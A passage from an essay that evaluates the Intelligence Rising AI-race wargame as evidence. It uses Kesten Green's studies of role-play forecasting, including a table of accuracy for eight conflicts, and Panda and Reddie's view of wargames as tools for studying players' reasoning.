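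Applying the games' results to the real world requires an argument that whatever caused the attacks in the games also exists in reality. Fear of a rival's permanent dominance might exist there, but a rule that gives a rival's success no value probably doesn't. Running more games cannot settle this, because they all share the same rules.

Counts would be more useful for comparing games with each other. Bartels, a wargaming researcher whose work Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, uses the term "alternative conditions" for policy games in which designers vary the situation to see how this affects players' decisions. The 43 games weren't designed this way. Their core rules stayed the same, while the players, facilitators and year changed together. A published count could show that games with a treaty had fewer attacks, but not whether the treaty was the reason.

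### Testing role-play against real decisions

Much of the evidence that role-play can predict what people do in real conflicts comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green compared role-play with the forecasts of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, and with the unaided judgement of ordinary participants.

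Green used six real conflicts whose outcomes were known, including a nurses' pay dispute and an argument among British Steel managers over an investment. Each participant read a description of one role and then a description of the conflict. The groups negotiated and tried to reach a decision, then matched the result to one on a list of possible outcomes. Most players were students. In the nurses' dispute, two played managers, two played union representatives and one played a mediator, who stepped in if the sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes. Of the 22 groups that role-played this dispute, 18 reached the real outcome.

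Across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. The game theorists were self-selected, because only 21 of the 558 people Green contacted returned at least one completed questionnaire.

Critics suggested that Green might have picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six because it didn't involve interaction between opposing parties. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each of the resulting eight conflicts.

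| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
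| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in every conflict, which people did not expect. When Green and a colleague asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each method would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

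The water dispute is the closest of the eight to Intelligence Rising. In 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was reducing the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries were military dictatorships, and their troops were massing on the border. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water, as nine of the ten role-play groups had predicted. Students playing hostile governments can therefore reach a peaceful outcome, even though they would not suffer in a war themselves.

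### How far Green's results apply to AI

Green studied conflicts that were already over, and for six of the eight, he or an earlier researcher listed the possible decisions after learning the outcome. The descriptions might have contained hints, but hints alone can't easily explain why role-play did so much better than unaided judgement. People using unaided judgement worked from the same descriptions and did little better than chance. Green also disguised names in most cases, and nobody who took part in the tests of the three added conflicts recognised the real case.

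A list of three to six options also makes prediction much easier. Players in Intelligence Rising can attempt almost anything, and nobody knows which options would belong on such a list. Even judging whether a forecast was correct would be hard. If a game ends with a Chinese cyber attack on Alphabet and the real crisis involves an American blockade, someone would have to decide whether the game had been partly right.

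Green's role-plays mostly took 30 to 90 minutes, and each predicted a single decision. An AI game covers a decade or more, and each decision affects the next. If a game had a 62% chance of predicting each of five important decisions, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 9% of the time. It could still predict the final outcome correctly after getting some of those decisions wrong, but readers couldn't rely on its account of the events that led there.

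Another difference is that students know what a pay rise is, and most can imagine a country running short of water, but nobody has seen RTAI. Players learn what it can do from the technology tree and the facilitator. If the designers are wrong about its capabilities, even players who behave exactly like real leaders will be responding to the wrong situation.

Green's players had nothing at stake and still predicted well, so the lack of real consequences is a weaker objection than it may seem. But they had only a role and a problem, with no victory conditions, whereas players in Intelligence Rising can win by getting far enough ahead of everyone else. Green's results therefore support plain role-play more than they support a competitive game with scores.

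Green mentions one exercise about an unfamiliar future. Contact Energy, an electricity company in New Zealand, had its executives play the managers of competing generators in a market that was about to change. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought companies would and should behave that Contact ignored the result. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and ignoring it had hurt the company. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to tell a researcher about an exercise that turned out to be right.

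Green's work also gives some support to counting outcomes. The most common decision among the role-play groups matched the real outcome in seven of the eight conflicts, so the most common ending of an AI game may be worth taking seriously. But the share of groups that chose a decision wasn't a good measure of its probability. On average, 62% of groups chose the real outcome, yet the most common choice was right more often than that. Eight conflicts are too few to work out how to convert shares into probabilities, and Green warns that the sample is small and that he can't show it is representative.

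### Using games to study reasoning

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames to study nuclear crises, put less emphasis on prediction. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they describe wargames as a way to examine human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. They think a game is valuable partly because it shows how and why players reach their decisions, especially if it is played only once or twice. A researcher might learn which intelligence reports players ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive.

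They think games are useful for studying nuclear war because no two countries have fought one. There has been no race to RTAI to study either. They also argue that games may be more realistic than surveys, since players face the consequences of their decisions within the game. But they don't reject counting outcomes altogether, and note that researchers increasingly design games to be played many times so that they can draw broader conclusions.

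On this view, a single game in which a runner-up attacks can be informative because the players can explain their reasons, which a count of attacks would leave out. If they say they would have accepted a rival's victory with a guarantee of autonomy, they have identified something for diplomats to work on. If they say they attacked because it was the last turn and they were losing, the attack mainly shows a problem with the game.

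The discussion after a game is particularly important for understanding players' reasoning. In the free-form games before 2020, Avin and colleagues asked players what had surprised them and asked them to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions, which they considered crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. The findings from the 43 games, however, come from the facilitators' notes and memories. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a runner-up will probably feel justified in attacking, they are interpreting players' motives, and they quote no players explaining the decision. The study is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than it could have been, although it still offers much more on reasons than on rates.

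If language models played, researchers could run many more games cheaply and read everything the models wrote about their decisions. But Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not people. They would rather use models to prepare scenarios, help facilitators judge unusual moves and search the notes afterwards for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their actions. Searching the notes this way would suit Intelligence Rising if facilitators recorded what players said.

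The facilitators say the game can change players' beliefs a great deal and makes transformative AI easier to discuss at work. These effects could make it a successful teaching game, but they aren't evidence that the beliefs are correct. Players who leave expecting rapid progress may have got that expectation from the game's deliberately fast schedule.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their account of these changes as an impression from talking to players during and just after games. They say a separate project is using surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. To learn how much players' beliefs changed, its researchers would need to survey them before and after the game, and again some months later to see whether the change lasted. In the interviews, they could also ask players why they raced, attacked or broke a treaty, which the facilitators' study does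 not explain.
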